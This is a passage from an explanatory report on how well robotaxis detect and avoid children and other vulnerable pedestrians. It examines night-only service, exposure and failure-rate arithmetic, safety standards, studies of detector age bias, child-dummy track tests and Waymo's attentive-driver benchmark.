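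### Does a car need a child class?

Cruise's staff argued that cars need to be more careful near children, which is the reason to classify them separately. A car that treats everyone alike must be either less careful than it should be near children or more careful than it needs to be near adults. Waymo has long said that its cars make the distinction. In 2015, when it was still a Google project, the team asked employees' children to stand around its parked cars in Halloween costumes to give the software practice at recognizing them (Waymo, *Making sure our software won’t get spooked by vampires*, 2015). Waymo (2019) said its cars drove "even more conservatively around children" because it expected them to be less predictable. It did not say how much slower the cars went or how often they recognized a child.

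One argument against slowing down only for people the car labels as children is that a child mistaken for an adult loses the extra protection, and the nuScenes figures suggest that this could happen often. A car that is cautious near every pedestrian avoids this problem and would also give more room to others who may move unexpectedly, such as drunk or confused adults. In *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection*, an earlier version of the nuScenes study, Peri, Dave and colleagues (2022) argue that labeling a child as an adult is much better than missing the child, but that is true only if the car is careful enough around adults.

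A robotaxi that slows down near every pedestrian makes trips longer. A 400-foot block takes about 11 seconds at 25 miles per hour and 18 at 15. At the lower speed, a two-mile trip through streets with someone on every sidewalk would take about three minutes longer, and the drivers behind would be delayed as much. A child class can save that time by letting the car keep its speed near people it is confident are adults. If the class is used that way, the car should slow down whenever it cannot rule out a child.

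Neither side's method works for a child the sensors cannot detect, such as one behind a parked van. The classifier has nothing to label, and the car has no visible pedestrian to be cautious around. It has to slow for the gap between parked vehicles instead. The stopping formula gives a speed of about 22 miles per hour if a child could appear 40 feet ahead, and about 14 if it could be 20 feet. Slowing for every gap on a street lined with parked cars would make a robotaxi very slow, so it needs some way to judge which gaps are likely to hide a child.

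A car that recognizes children nearby could infer that others might be hidden. In Santa Monica, the child ran out from behind a double-parked SUV within two blocks of an elementary school during drop-off, with other children and a crossing guard in the area. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) says the agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution given, among other things, the school and the presence of "young pedestrians". With a map of schools and their hours, the car could have inferred that children might be hidden without having to tell children from adults, but such a map would not help outside a birthday party or at a playground on a Saturday.

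## What night-only operation does to the risk

A company whose cars sometimes fail near children can improve the cars or, as with night-only service, keep them away from children. How much this improves safety depends on three numbers, only one of which is sure to change with operating hours.

### Miles, encounters and failures

The number of collisions with children that a fleet should expect is a product:

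expected collisions = miles driven × child encounters per mile × chance of failure per encounter

An encounter is any occasion when a child is close enough to the car's path that the car may have to respond. A failure is an encounter that ends in a collision. A company that counts every child in view will record more encounters and a lower failure rate than if it counts only children who step into the road. Multiplying encounters by the failure rate gives the same number of collisions either way, provided the company uses one definition of an encounter for both numbers.

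The mileage in the example below is realistic, since *Autonomous Vehicle Policy Issues* (Koopman, 2023) put each company's total in San Francisco at about 5 million miles. The other numbers are invented. A car meets a child every 10 miles by day and every 100 miles at night, and it fails once in a million encounters.

| Service | Miles | Child encounters | Expected collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 5 million | 500,000 | 0.5 |
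| Night | 5 million | 50,000 | 0.05 |
| Night, with ten times the fleet | 50 million | 500,000 | 0.5 |

If collisions happen independently of one another, the day service has about a 39 percent chance of hitting at least one child and the smaller night service about 5 percent. The night operator would probably see no collisions and might conclude that its cars were good at avoiding children, although the cars are identical in every row. With ten times as many cars on the road, the night operator's expected number of collisions with children rises back to 0.5, so night-only service protects children best while a fleet is small.

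The formula also shows that a single published collision rate is not enough to work out how well a car avoids children. Cruise's estimate of one collision with a child every 300 million miles would fit a car that meets a child every 100 miles and fails once in 3 million encounters. It would also fit a car that meets a child every 10 miles and fails once in 30 million encounters, making that car ten times as good at avoiding children.

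The example assumes that the car fails equally often by day and by night. If darkness made failure ten times as likely, the expected number of collisions for the night service would be 0.5, the same as for the day service. The actual effect of darkness depends on how much the car relies on cameras, and it could be small with lidar.

### When pedestrians die

National crash records give a rough idea of how night differs from day. NHTSA's *Pedestrians* (2026) reports that 7,080 pedestrians died in traffic crashes in the United States in 2024. Of these, 172 were 14 or younger, and NHTSA's *Children* (2026) lists the hours at which they died. The columns add up to slightly more than 100 percent because of rounding.

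| Time of day | Share of child pedestrian deaths | Share of all pedestrian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 9 a.m. | 11% | 9% |
| 9 a.m. to noon | 7% | 4% |
| Noon to 3 p.m. | 11% | 5% |
| 3 to 6 p.m. | 28% | 9% |
| 6 to 9 p.m. | 22% | 24% |
| 9 p.m. to midnight | 14% | 23% |
| Midnight to 3 a.m. | 4% | 14% |
| 3 to 6 a.m. | 4% | 13% |

Half of all pedestrian deaths happened between 9 p.m. and 6 a.m., compared with 22 percent of child pedestrian deaths, or about 38 children. Children made up roughly 1 percent of the pedestrians who died in those hours and nearly 4 percent of those who died during the rest of the day. Just over half of the children died in daylight and 40 percent in the dark, while 76 percent of pedestrians of all ages died in the dark.

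Younger children are the least likely to be out late. In 2023, 49 percent of pedestrian deaths among children under 12 happened between 4 and 8 p.m., while those aged 12 to 19 died most often between 8 p.m. and midnight (Safe Kids, *Traffic-Related Pedestrian Injury Fact Sheet*, 2025). A larger share of non-fatal crashes seems to happen during the day. In an analysis of 3,823 crashes involving children, described in the review *Children's independent mobility during dark hours*, more than three quarters happened in daylight and 16 percent after dark under outdoor lighting.

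So a night-only service almost certainly meets far fewer children, but each mile it drives is not necessarily safer for them. According to the National Academies' *Improving Pedestrian Safety at Night* (2025), Americans drove only 20 percent of their vehicle miles between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. in 2017. The share driven after 9 p.m. must be smaller, yet 22 percent of child pedestrian deaths happened in those hours. By this rough measure, human drivers kill at least as many children per mile after 9 p.m. as earlier. The comparison uses 2024 deaths and 2017 mileage and rests on about 38 children, so it cannot give a precise ratio.

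For pedestrians of all ages, the gap is much wider. The hours from 6 p.m. to 6 a.m. accounted for 20 percent of driving and about 74 percent of pedestrian deaths, so each mile driven was about 11 times as deadly for pedestrians at night as during the day. Only 22 percent of walking trips began in those hours, so more walking does not explain the difference. Each encounter with a car was more dangerous, probably because drivers saw less, drove faster on emptier roads and were more often drunk.

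A robotaxi that can't be drunk, has lidar and is limited to 30 miles per hour should avoid much of that extra danger. But the record of human drivers shows that the chance of failure per encounter can rise enough at night to cancel the drop in encounters, so a company has to measure that chance in the dark instead of using its daytime figure.

### Whom the car meets instead

The people a robotaxi meets at 1 a.m. are mostly adults, and many are hard to see or predict. In 27 percent of the fatal pedestrian crashes that NHTSA counted in 2024, a pedestrian who died had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.08, the legal limit for drivers in most states. That figure covers all hours, but the drinking may be concentrated late at night, since 47 percent of weekend deaths occurred between 9 p.m. and 3 a.m., compared with 30 percent of weekday deaths. Cruise said it wanted to serve people coming home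 late, who share the streets with others walking home.

Of the pedestrians who died, 73 percent were not at an intersection. The woman whom Uber's test car killed in Tempe was also not at an intersection, and she was close to the average victim's age of 48. Both she and the pedestrian whom Cruise's car dragged in October 2023 were adults hit at night.

NHTSA counts people lying or sitting in the road as pedestrians, but not people in wheelchairs or children in strollers. Its figures therefore cannot show whether night-only service reduces the danger to wheelchair users.

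To compare day and night fairly, a company would have to apply the formula to each group and add up the results. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that moving to nights cuts encounters with children from 0.1 to 0.01 per mile but raises encounters with drunk adults from 0.01 to 0.05. The car would then have 0.09 fewer encounters with children per mile and 0.04 more with drunk adults. If it were more than 2.25 times as likely to hit a drunk adult as a child in an encounter, the move would increase total collisions.

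Who bears the risk also matters, not just the total. In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a technology that halves road deaths but doubles the number of pedestrians killed, and argue that many people would rightly object to it. They argue that companies should treat shifting risk onto a vulnerable group as a design constraint, even if overall risk falls. Night-only service shifts risk away from children, which most people would welcome, but it concentrates the remaining risk on people who are drunk, homeless or working late.

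### What the safety standards ask for

Engineers have long treated reduced exposure as a legitimate way to reduce risk. ISO 26262, the main standard for car electronics and software, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard for severity, exposure and controllability, and the ratings set how rigorous the engineering has to be. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) explains that exposure means being in a situation that would be dangerous if the failure happened at that moment, and controllability means the ability of the people involved to avoid harm by reacting in time. Lowering exposure by one class generally lowers the requirement by one step. A driverless car has no driver to react, so the child may be the only person who can prevent the collision.

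Trouble recognizing children is usually not a malfunction, because the software may be doing exactly what its engineers built it to do. It falls under ISO 21448, which covers hazards from incomplete specifications and from the technical limits of the system. According to *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), the process runs roughly as follows:

1. Engineers specify the system and its operational design domain.
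2. They identify hazards, rate them and set acceptance criteria, meaning the level of risk they will tolerate.
3. They look for weaknesses and for the conditions that trigger them, and estimate how often harm would result.
4. If the risk is too high, they change the system and assess it again.
5. After release, they monitor the system for problems they missed.

The changes in step 4 can be limits on how the cars operate instead of better software. ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448) lists "functional restrictions" alongside system modification among the measures for improving safety. A company that restricted its cars to night hours because of children could therefore be following the standard.

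Limiting a robotaxi service to night hours would not by itself satisfy any of the standard's requirements for evidence. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), the standard requires tests showing that the remaining risk meets the acceptance criteria, an argument that the risk from unidentified dangerous scenarios also meets them, and checks after release on whether the original risk estimate was accurate. For a night-only service, the operator would have to estimate how many children the cars meet at night and how often the cars fail, then compare both estimates with what happens on the road.

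*On Quantification* points out that ISO 21448 adopts the older standard's definition of exposure unchanged, then applies the word to scenarios that contain a triggering condition without defining that usage. One engineer might measure exposure to children as hours driven while children are about, and another as the number of children who come out from behind parked cars. Night-only service would reduce both, but probably by different amounts.

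UL 4600, a standard for autonomous vehicles, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. Koopman and Widen report that it strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which would reveal a trade-off between the risks to children and to drunk adults that separate ratings might hide. The standard also requires companies to track safety performance indicators in service, and it allows for substantial uncertainty at launch. A night-only service could track the number of children encountered per thousand miles, with an alert if the number rose above the estimate in the safety case.

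Outsiders could infer much more from an operating limit if they knew the company's acceptance criteria. Suppose a company tolerates one collision with a child every 50 million miles, and its cars meet children at the rates in the first example. Daytime service would be acceptable only if the cars failed in fewer than one in 5 million encounters, and night service only if they failed in fewer than one in 500,000. If the company ran only at night because of children, its own estimate of the failure rate would have to lie between those two figures. But companies do not publish their criteria, and the inference does not hold if they chose the hours for another reason.

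### Koopman's objection

Koopman objects that a company cannot be sure it is avoiding children when its cars cannot always detect them. The estimate of how rarely the cars meet children may come from the same software that has trouble recognizing them, in which case every child it labels as an adult would be missing from the count.

The error can also make the limit look more effective than it is. In the first example, night service cuts child encounters to a tenth. Suppose the software recognizes 80 percent of the children it meets by day but only 40 percent at night. The company would log 0.08 encounters per mile by day and 0.004 at night, a twentyfold reduction. The children most likely to be missing from the logs are small, distant or half hidden, and they are also among the hardest to avoid.

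Koopman and Widen argue more broadly that a driverless car must enforce its own limits, a job that standards and engineers have traditionally left to a human operator. Their example is a system that saw too few people in yellow clothing during training and so fails to recognize a construction worker as such, or even as a person. A car can easily keep to set hours, but that does not help it detect any children it encounters during those hours.

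### Counting children by other means

The company can estimate exposure without relying on the car, using recordings labeled by people, travel surveys or school timetables.

Labeled recordings are the best of the three. A company could pick 10,000 night miles at random and pay people to mark every child. At one encounter per 100 miles, they would find about 100, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent. The sample has to be random because reviewing only the moments that the software flagged would leave out children it failed to detect. People also make mistakes, especially with small or distant figures, and cannot label a child whom no sensor recorded. This method still largely answers Koopman's point about exposure. Cruise had at least the beginnings of such a count from the workers who identified missed children.

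Travel surveys are independent of the car, but they are too coarse to estimate how many nine-year-olds walk in one San Francisco district at 11 p.m. The National Academies call the national household survey the best available source on walking by time of day, but warn that its sample is small and becomes less reliable when researchers divide it by demographic group. This estimate would require dividing it by age, place and hour. The survey does suggest that exposure changes with the season. The share of walking trips that began between 6 p.m. and 6 a.m. was about 15 percent in October 2017 and about 30 percent in June, so a company that measured exposure in the fall could be badly wrong by summer.

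School timetables are easy to obtain and can be used to identify some dangerous hours. In crashes related to school transportation between 2014 and 2023, more school-age pedestrians died from 7 to 8 a.m. and from 3 to 4 p.m. than at any other hour, according to NHTSA's *School-Transportation-Related Traffic Crashes*. But children spend much of their outdoor time away from school, at hours a timetable would not identify. A Japanese study, *A Method for Locational Risk Estimation of Vehicle–Children Accidents*, found that cars mostly hit elementary school pupils when they were out playing or visiting friends and shops, often between 4 and 5 p.m. Safe Kids counted more deaths among pedestrians under 20 on Sundays than on any other day, and more in summer than in any other season.

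The Japanese study gives some support for using a school map alongside the timetable. Most of the crashes that happened outside the school commute were still on school routes or within about 100 meters of them, so a robotaxi could take extra care on those streets all day, including on weekends. But a night-only operator needs an estimate of how many children are out at 11 p.m., which neither the map nor the timetable can provide.

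None of these methods measures how often the car fails when it meets a child. Koopman's objection is much weaker when a company audits its recordings, but even an accurate count of encounters leaves that failure rate, the last term of the formula, unknown.

### Less to learn from

Night-only service makes the failure rate per encounter harder to measure. As a rule of thumb, a company needs about 3 million encounters without a collision to be 95 percent confident that its cars fail less than once per million encounters. That takes 30 million miles of daytime driving if there is one encounter every 10 miles, and 300 million miles at night if there is one every 100 miles. Koopman put the distance needed to prove safety at more than 100 million miles, when each company had driven about 5 million in San Francisco.

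Companies also learn from near misses, hard braking and children whom the software labeled wrongly, all of which are far more common than collisions. But these events also become rarer in proportion to encounters with children. The night service in the first example would supply a tenth as much material for training and testing as daytime service, and most of it would involve older children.

Restricting service to night makes a common hazard rare, and rare hazards are the hardest to find by driving. Koopman and Widen describe the danger of a "heavy-tailed" distribution, in which many hazards each occur so seldom that a lot of them remain undiscovered at launch. A toddler falling off a curb is unusual even during the day, and a fleet that drives only at night may never record one.

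A company can avoid much of this drawback by running its driverless service at night while testing by day with a person ready to brake. This lets it collect the data it needs on children before it extends its driverless hours. Daytime testing doesn't guarantee enough of that data, as Cruise's shortage showed. How much it helps depends on where the cars drive and whether anyone searches the recordings for children.

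The remaining risk falls on the occasional child who is out at night. If the company limited the hours instead of fixing the software, a child who steps off the curb at 11 p.m. encounters the same system that the company considered too risky for the afternoon, and its cameras have poorer light.

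## Tests of detecting and avoiding children and other vulnerable pedestrians

Night-only service reduces the number of children a robotaxi meets, but the danger in each encounter depends on how well the car detects and avoids them. Outsiders cannot test a company's robotaxi without its cooperation, so most published evidence comes from indirect tests. Researchers run publicly available detectors on labeled street photographs and count the people the detectors miss. Safety organizations drive ordinary cars with automatic braking toward child dummies. Waymo simulates traffic conflicts and compares its software with a model of an attentive human driver.

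### The age gap in street photographs

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) labels 589 pedestrians in a public set of urban photographs by apparent sex and as child or adult, counting anyone before puberty as a child. Brandão then compared how often 33 existing detectors missed each group. A detector misses a person when none of its boxes overlaps the person's true box by at least half.

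Twenty-seven of the 33 detectors, including all of the best 24, missed children more often than adults. The gap averaged about 4 percentage points, and about 7 among the best 24, which missed children roughly 1.4 times as often as adults. Most of the detectors also missed women slightly more often than men, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

Only about 40 of the pedestrians were children, Brandão labeled them all himself, and the photographs did not come from cars. He suggested that the detectors had learned mostly from pictures of adults, partly because children are in school during working hours. He also noticed that the most accurate detector had one of the widest gaps but still found more children than the next most accurate. A company that chose a detector for its narrow gap could therefore miss more children.

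In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison on a much larger scale, testing eight deep-learning detectors on 8,311 images from cameras on cars in Europe and the United States. Four were general detectors that also find cars and traffic lights, and four were built only for pedestrians.

Two annotators independently labeled each person as a child or an adult from physical appearance, and a third person helped settle disagreements. The annotators agreed closely, scoring 0.83 to 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They labeled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and had little or nothing blocking them from view. This produced 20,115 age labels, 591 of them for children.

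On average, the detectors missed 43.89 percent of the children and 23.75 percent of the adults, but the results varied widely between detectors.

| Detector | Type | Adults missed | Children missed | Child rate divided by adult rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade R-CNN | General | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2 |
| Faster R-CNN | General | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.0 |
| YOLOX | General | 12.6% | 42.5% | 3.4 |
| RetinaNet | General | 14.4% | 44.3% | 3.1 |
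| MGAN | Pedestrian | 33.6% | 46.5% | 1.4 |
| ALFNet | Pedestrian | 36.6% | 53.5% | 1.5 |
| CSP | Pedestrian | 37.7% | 50.4% | 1.3 |
| PRNet | Pedestrian | 44.7% | 61.3% | 1.4 |

The detectors that were best at finding adults were also best at finding children, but they outperformed the other detectors by much more on adults. Faster R-CNN missed about one adult in 19 and one child in four. If that pattern holds as detectors improve, children will make up a growing share of the people they miss. The percentage-point gap between the miss rates for children and adults is also a poor way to rank detectors. PRNet's gap was 17 points, compared with 21 for Faster R-CNN, but PRNet missed more than twice as many children.

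To test whether the shortage of children in the data had caused the gap, Li and colleagues randomly discarded up to four fifths of the adults. The gap hardly changed. However, discarding adults does not add children, and the results for night and rain are based on very few children.

| Light | Adults missed | Children missed | Gap | Children in the images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 18.8% | 41.3% | 22.5 points | 520 |
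| Night | 37.7% | 63.2% | 25.5 points | 71 |

The counts in the last column are calculated from the published percentages. The gap between the child and adult miss rates widened by three percentage points at night. That is about two of the 71 children, so it is weak evidence that darkness hurts detection of children more than detection of adults. The evidence that darkness makes both groups harder to detect is much stronger, since the adult miss rate doubled and the child miss rate rose by half. In one set of night images from European cities, seven of the eight detectors also missed women significantly more often than men, which they had not done by day.

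Rain raised the average miss rates to 29 percent for adults and 51 percent for children, but the figure for children seems to be based on only 20 children.

### Newer detectors and fused sensors

More recent work has looked for the causes of missed detections, some of which apply to children even in data without age labels. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* tests eight detectors, including versions of YOLOv12, a general detector released in 2025, on 194,909 pedestrians from 31 European cities. It measures the effects of the hidden joints and closed legs described earlier. Averaged over the detectors, a hidden joint in the lower body raised the miss rate by 21 percentage points, compared with 12 for the upper body and 5 for the head. Standing with the legs straight and close together raised it by about 7 points.

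The researchers repeated the analysis on people more than 110 pixels tall and found the same weaknesses, so small size in the image does not explain them. Retraining the smaller YOLOv12 model on pedestrian images reduced most of the gaps. Retraining might also reduce an age gap, but the study had no age labels to test this.

In the same data, the miss rate depends heavily on the confidence threshold. Before retraining, the smaller YOLOv12 model missed 6 percent of pedestrians when the researchers accepted every box and 62 percent when they accepted only boxes scoring at least 0.75. A company's reported miss rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the company also reports the threshold.

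Photographs also make it hard to isolate the effect of darkness, because the night images show different streets and people from the day images. Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake (2024), in *Fairness in Autonomous Driving*, used a driving simulator so they could keep the same pedestrians and change only the light or the fog. They tested a detector built on a transformer, a type of neural network. Skin tone and body size both affected detection, depending on who else was in the scene. In thick fog, the detector sometimes reported people who were not there, with a confidence as high as 0.8.

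In the nuScenes tests by Ma and colleagues, a lidar-only detector found 95.5 percent of pedestrians when the researchers ignored errors about the type of pedestrian. That is far better than the camera detectors in the table above, although the two studies scored detections differently. Most pedestrians in the nuScenes tests were adults, so the figure could be high even if the detector did badly with children.

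Ma and colleagues also made some progress on recognizing children as children. They kept the lidar detector but replaced the camera detector paired with it, and the score for children rose from 16.7 with an older camera detector to 32.1 with their best system. Training on extra images also raised the average score for rare classes. These results are encouraging for a company with a large fleet, which can collect many more images.

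Distance is a harder problem. The best system's score for children dropped from 37.0 within 30 meters to almost zero beyond that, while its score for strollers, which have a distinctive shape, fell only from 42.0 to 40.5. A car that relied on recognizing children to decide when to slow down would often slow down late.

None of this establishes how a car should behave after it has recognized a child. Based on a review of research, not tests of robotaxis, *VLM-VPI* claims that existing systems predict and respond to children, adults and older people in the same way, and brake needlessly for pedestrians who have already decided to wait. This claim is probably too sweeping, since Waymo said in 2019 that its cars drove more conservatively around children.

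### Wheelchair users and people with canes

Datasets recorded from cars seldom separate people who use mobility aids from other pedestrians. *PMMA* (Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau, 2026) describes a dataset that does, recorded in a Montreal parking lot. Graduate students used wheelchairs, walkers and canes in front of a camera on a four-meter pole, and the researchers labeled more than 28,000 images with nine categories of pedestrian. They trained seven detectors on some of the images and tested them on others.

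Among single pedestrians, people propelling their own wheelchairs were the easiest to recognize. The best detector scored 72.2 out of 100 for them, compared with 44.1 for pedestrians with no aid. The best score was 52.2 for people using walkers but only 14.0 for cane users, because a cane is thin and the detectors confused its users with other pedestrians. As with children in nuScenes, a low score can reflect people the detector misclassified as well as people it missed.

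Whether that confusion matters depends on how the car uses the label. Overlooking a cane matters little if the software gives everyone on foot plenty of time to cross. But if it assumes that a pedestrian will reach the far curb in the usual time, the car could set off too soon in front of someone who walks slowly. A blind pedestrian's white cane is also thin, and a car that missed it would lack a warning that the person may not have seen the car.

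The wheelchair scores are encouraging, but they probably overstate how well the detectors would work on the road. The researchers trained and tested the detectors in the same parking lot on a single partly cloudy day, and none of the students normally used a mobility aid. The camera was also on a pole, where it could see over obstacles that would block the view from a car. The result suggests that detectors can learn to recognize wheelchair users from enough examples, but it does not show that a detector trained mainly on people walking will recognize them.

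Older datasets are no more like night driving. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction at Traffic* (2025), on thermal detection at traffic lights, describes one dataset of more than 17,000 images from indoor places such as hospitals and another of 5,819 images.

A more serious omission for a night-only service is that none of these photograph studies reports a separate score for people lying in the road. A detector could do well overall while missing many of them.

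### From a photograph to a moving car

Missing children in 44 percent of images does not mean that a robotaxi would miss 44 percent of the children it passed. Brandão pointed out that a car sees the same pedestrian in many images as it approaches, and that most automated cars also carry lidar. If a car took ten images a second and each miss were independent of the others, the chance of missing a child for a whole second would be about 1 in 3,700.

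Misses in successive images are not independent, though. If a parked car hides a child's legs in one image, it probably still hides them a tenth of a second later, and a child in an unusual costume wears it in every image. The true miss rate for a whole encounter lies somewhere between 1 in 3,800 and 44 percent, and tests on single photographs cannot narrow that range. Researchers could narrow it by scoring whole approaches, counting a child as missed only if the car did not detect the child in time to stop.

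Public detectors also differ from the ones in robotaxis, which companies train on far more driving data. These differences suggest that robotaxis should do better than the published figures. However, the choice of test images suggests they would do worse, because Li and colleagues, like most researchers, left out small and heavily hidden pedestrians. Robotaxis also have to detect these pedestrians, such as a child behind a van.

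The tests also measure only whether a system detects pedestrians, not whether the car avoids them. Cruise's car detected a toddler-sized dummy but still struck it, and that run would have counted as a success in a test that measured only the miss rate.

### Child dummies on test tracks

Track tests check the whole system, from sensors to brakes, but nearly all the public ones involve driver-assistance systems in ordinary cars. In 2019 the American Automobile Association (AAA), a drivers' organization, tested automatic braking for pedestrians on four sedans: a Chevrolet Malibu, a Honda Accord, a Tesla Model 3 and a Toyota Camry. At 20 miles per hour in daylight, the cars avoided an adult dummy crossing the road in 40 percent of runs. When a child dummy darted out from between two parked cars, they hit it in 89 percent of runs. AAA judged the systems ineffective at 30 miles per hour, and also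 at night.

The adult dummy crossed in the open, but the child dummy came out from behind a car, which gave the system less time to react regardless of the dummy's size. The difference between the two results may therefore not be an age gap like the one in photographs. Testing an adult dummy darting out from the same place would have separated the effect of size from the effect of having less time to react.

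Safety programs have since made pedestrian tests routine. Euro NCAP, the European program that gives new cars star ratings, and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body that insurers fund, both test with a dummy of a child about seven years old. So does the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which adopted a rule in 2024 requiring nearly all new light vehicles to have automatic braking for pedestrians by September 2029.

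| Program | Child test | Light in the child test | Dummies in the night tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP (through 2025) | Runs out from behind parked cars; car at up to 37 mph | Daylight | Adults |
| IIHS | Runs out from behind parked cars; car at 12 and 25 mph | Daylight | Adults |
| NHTSA rule, as adopted in 2024 | Runs out from behind parked cars; car at up to 31 mph | Daylight | Adults |

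NHTSA's rule requires the car to avoid touching the dummy, while Euro NCAP and IIHS also give credit for slowing down before a collision. These programs have the same problem as AAA's tests, because the child dummy comes from behind an obstruction and most of the adult dummies do not. They also don't test with a child in the dark. That is reasonable for programs that can run only a few scenarios, since most child pedestrian deaths happen outside the late-night hours. But a car can earn top marks without being tested on a child in the dark, which a night-only robotaxi would occasionally encounter.

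Evidence from real roads supports AAA's concern about darkness. IIHS reported in 2022 that cars with automatic braking for pedestrians had a pedestrian crash rate 27 percent lower than similar cars without it, but the rate was no lower on unlit roads at night.

A driver-assistance system typically relies on a forward camera, often with radar and without lidar, and is designed to brake late, when the driver has failed to. A robotaxi has more sensors, facing every direction, and can slow down long before an emergency. AAA's results therefore do not show that a robotaxi would have hit the child dummy nine times out of ten. High ratings for newer cars do not show that a robotaxi would avoid the dummy either, because a different company wrote the robotaxi's software.

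*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes a test of software somewhat closer to a robotaxi's, because the models take in camera images and plan the car's path instead of only triggering the brakes. In an empty parking lot, the researchers hid a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board behind a parked vehicle and pulled it across the car's path with a rope.

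One kind of further training raised the collision-free rate of a model called AutoVLA from 56 to 74 percent. The model slowed in anticipation for gaps between parked cars in 58 percent of cases, up from 22 percent. But in matching control scenarios it braked unnecessarily 13 percent of the time, and it made less progress along the road. These rates may come from simulated runs rather than the parking lot.

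The choice of scoring method also affected the results. In one simulated test, a second model, ReCogDrive, was collision-free 77 percent of the time after one kind of further training and 53 percent after another. The researchers suggest that the second kind concentrated on the first point of each planned path, while the test scored the whole path. A company that reports a collision-free rate in simulation should therefore also report what it counted as a collision and how much of the planned path it scored.

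### Waymo's attentive-driver model

Waymo has published a more detailed account of its testing than most robotaxi companies have. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes its Collision Avoidance Testing program, which uses structured tests and simulation to cover urgent situations that other road users cause. Waymo draws the scenarios from research on ordinary driving, from events its cars have met on public roads, and from a systematic list of the skills needed within its operational design domain.

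*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how Waymo decides whether its software passes. Waymo runs each conflict with its own system and with a model of a sober, awake driver who is watching the road, called NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict"). It then compares the number of collisions and injury-causing collisions for each.

The most important setting in the model is its response time, the delay between the start of a conflict and the driver's reaction. Waymo based it on a statistical distribution fitted to human drivers whose eyes were on the road, and can make the test harder by choosing a faster response from that distribution. It uses a faster response for conflicts with vulnerable road users than for conflicts with vehicles, so its software has to meet a higher standard around people on foot. At 25 miles per hour, cutting the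 response time by a fifth of a second gives the model driver about seven more feet to brake.

NIEON is a demanding benchmark because many real drivers are distracted, tired or drunk when they crash. But it may be too easy in how it treats speed, which matters most for children. In the earlier example of a child who runs out 40 feet ahead, a software-driven car doing 25 mph with a half-second response hits the child at about 13 mph, while the model driver at the same speed with a one-second response hits the child at about 23 mph. A human who had slowed to 15 mph because of the parked cars would stop with about seven feet to spare, even with a one-second response.

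A comparison between a robotaxi and a model driver depends on the speed at which the model driver enters the conflict. If the model driver starts at the robotaxi's speed, the test measures reactions but not the decision to slow down near a school. Critics could reasonably ask for a second benchmark that models a careful driver who adjusts speed to the street. The choice of starting speed became a practical issue when Waymo compared its car with an attentive human after the car's collision with a child in Santa Monica.

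Waymo's benchmark for vulnerable road users covers both adults and children, so good results with many adults could outweigh poor results with a few children unless Waymo scores children separately.

Waymo chose the scenarios, the model driver's response time and the pass mark, and it ran the tests. The tests therefore leave out any scenario that nobody at Waymo thought of. Waymo's control of the tests does not make the results wrong. The company knows its cars and their roads better than anyone, and a fixed list of tests from an outside body would encourage companies to train for those tests, as carmakers can for Euro NCAP's.

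In another 2022 study, Waymo had less control over the selection, because it chose the place and the period but not the individual crashes. It reconstructed fatal crashes that had happened around Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what its system and the NIEON driver would have done in place of the driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. Waymo's system prevented 75 percent of the collisions and lowered the risk of serious injury by 93 percent, compared with 62.5 percent and 84 percent for the NIEON driver. The study covered few crashes, and probably hardly any involved children, since only about one in 40 Americans killed as pedestrians is 14 or younger.

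### Children and darkness in the three kinds of test

Photograph tests and track tests both produce more failures with children than with adults, but for different reasons. The children in the photographs were mostly in plain view, so the gap comes from their size, their posture and the shortage of training examples. On the track, the child is hidden until the last moment, and the main difficulty is the car's speed and the short time it has to react. A robotaxi with lidar may largely avoid the first problem, but better sensors on the car would not solve the second.

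Waymo's method compares a robotaxi with an attentive driver and does not measure whether the robotaxi performs worse around children than around adults. A robotaxi could beat the attentive driver in every simulated encounter with a child and still hit children far more often than adults, because the attentive driver would too. It could also be much worse at detecting children than adults and still beat that driver, as long as it detected the children in time to brake. A company can therefore truthfully report that its cars outperform a careful human around pedestrians while its engineers worry about how the cars perform around children.

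The test results conflict more clearly on darkness. Camera detectors missed twice as many adults at night as by day, and the automatic brakes that AAA tested were of little use after dark. Lidar should remove much of that handicap, and Waymo's simulations may even favor its cars at night. If the modeled human driver can respond only once the headlights reach a pedestrian, software that detected the person earlier by lidar has more time to respond, and a strong result at night would partly reflect the limited reach of headlights.

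Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that moving a camera-reliant service to night hours cuts its encounters with children to a tenth, and that failures rise in proportion to the miss rates Li and colleagues found for children, from 41 to 63 percent. By this rough calculation, expected collisions with children would still fall by about 85 percent. The miss rate for adults doubled, so by the same reasoning the service would hit more adults unless it met fewer than half as many per mile at night.

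## Crash records of robotaxi fleets

Crash records include situations that nobody thought to stage in a test. By mid-2026, Waymo had driven far enough without a human at the wheel for its crash record to be statistically meaningful. The record provides much less evidence about children, because no operator publishes the ages of the people its cars have hit.

### Comparing a fleet with human drivers

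A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the distance driven, usually in millions of miles. To calculate a benchmark rate for human drivers, researchers generally take crash counts from police reports and mileage from government traffic estimates.

Robotaxi companies count each of their cars that crashes, so the human crash rate they are compared with has to count vehicles too. American police reported 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles. According to Waymo, that makes 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi that matched the average driver would look more than 70 percent worse if compared with the lower number.

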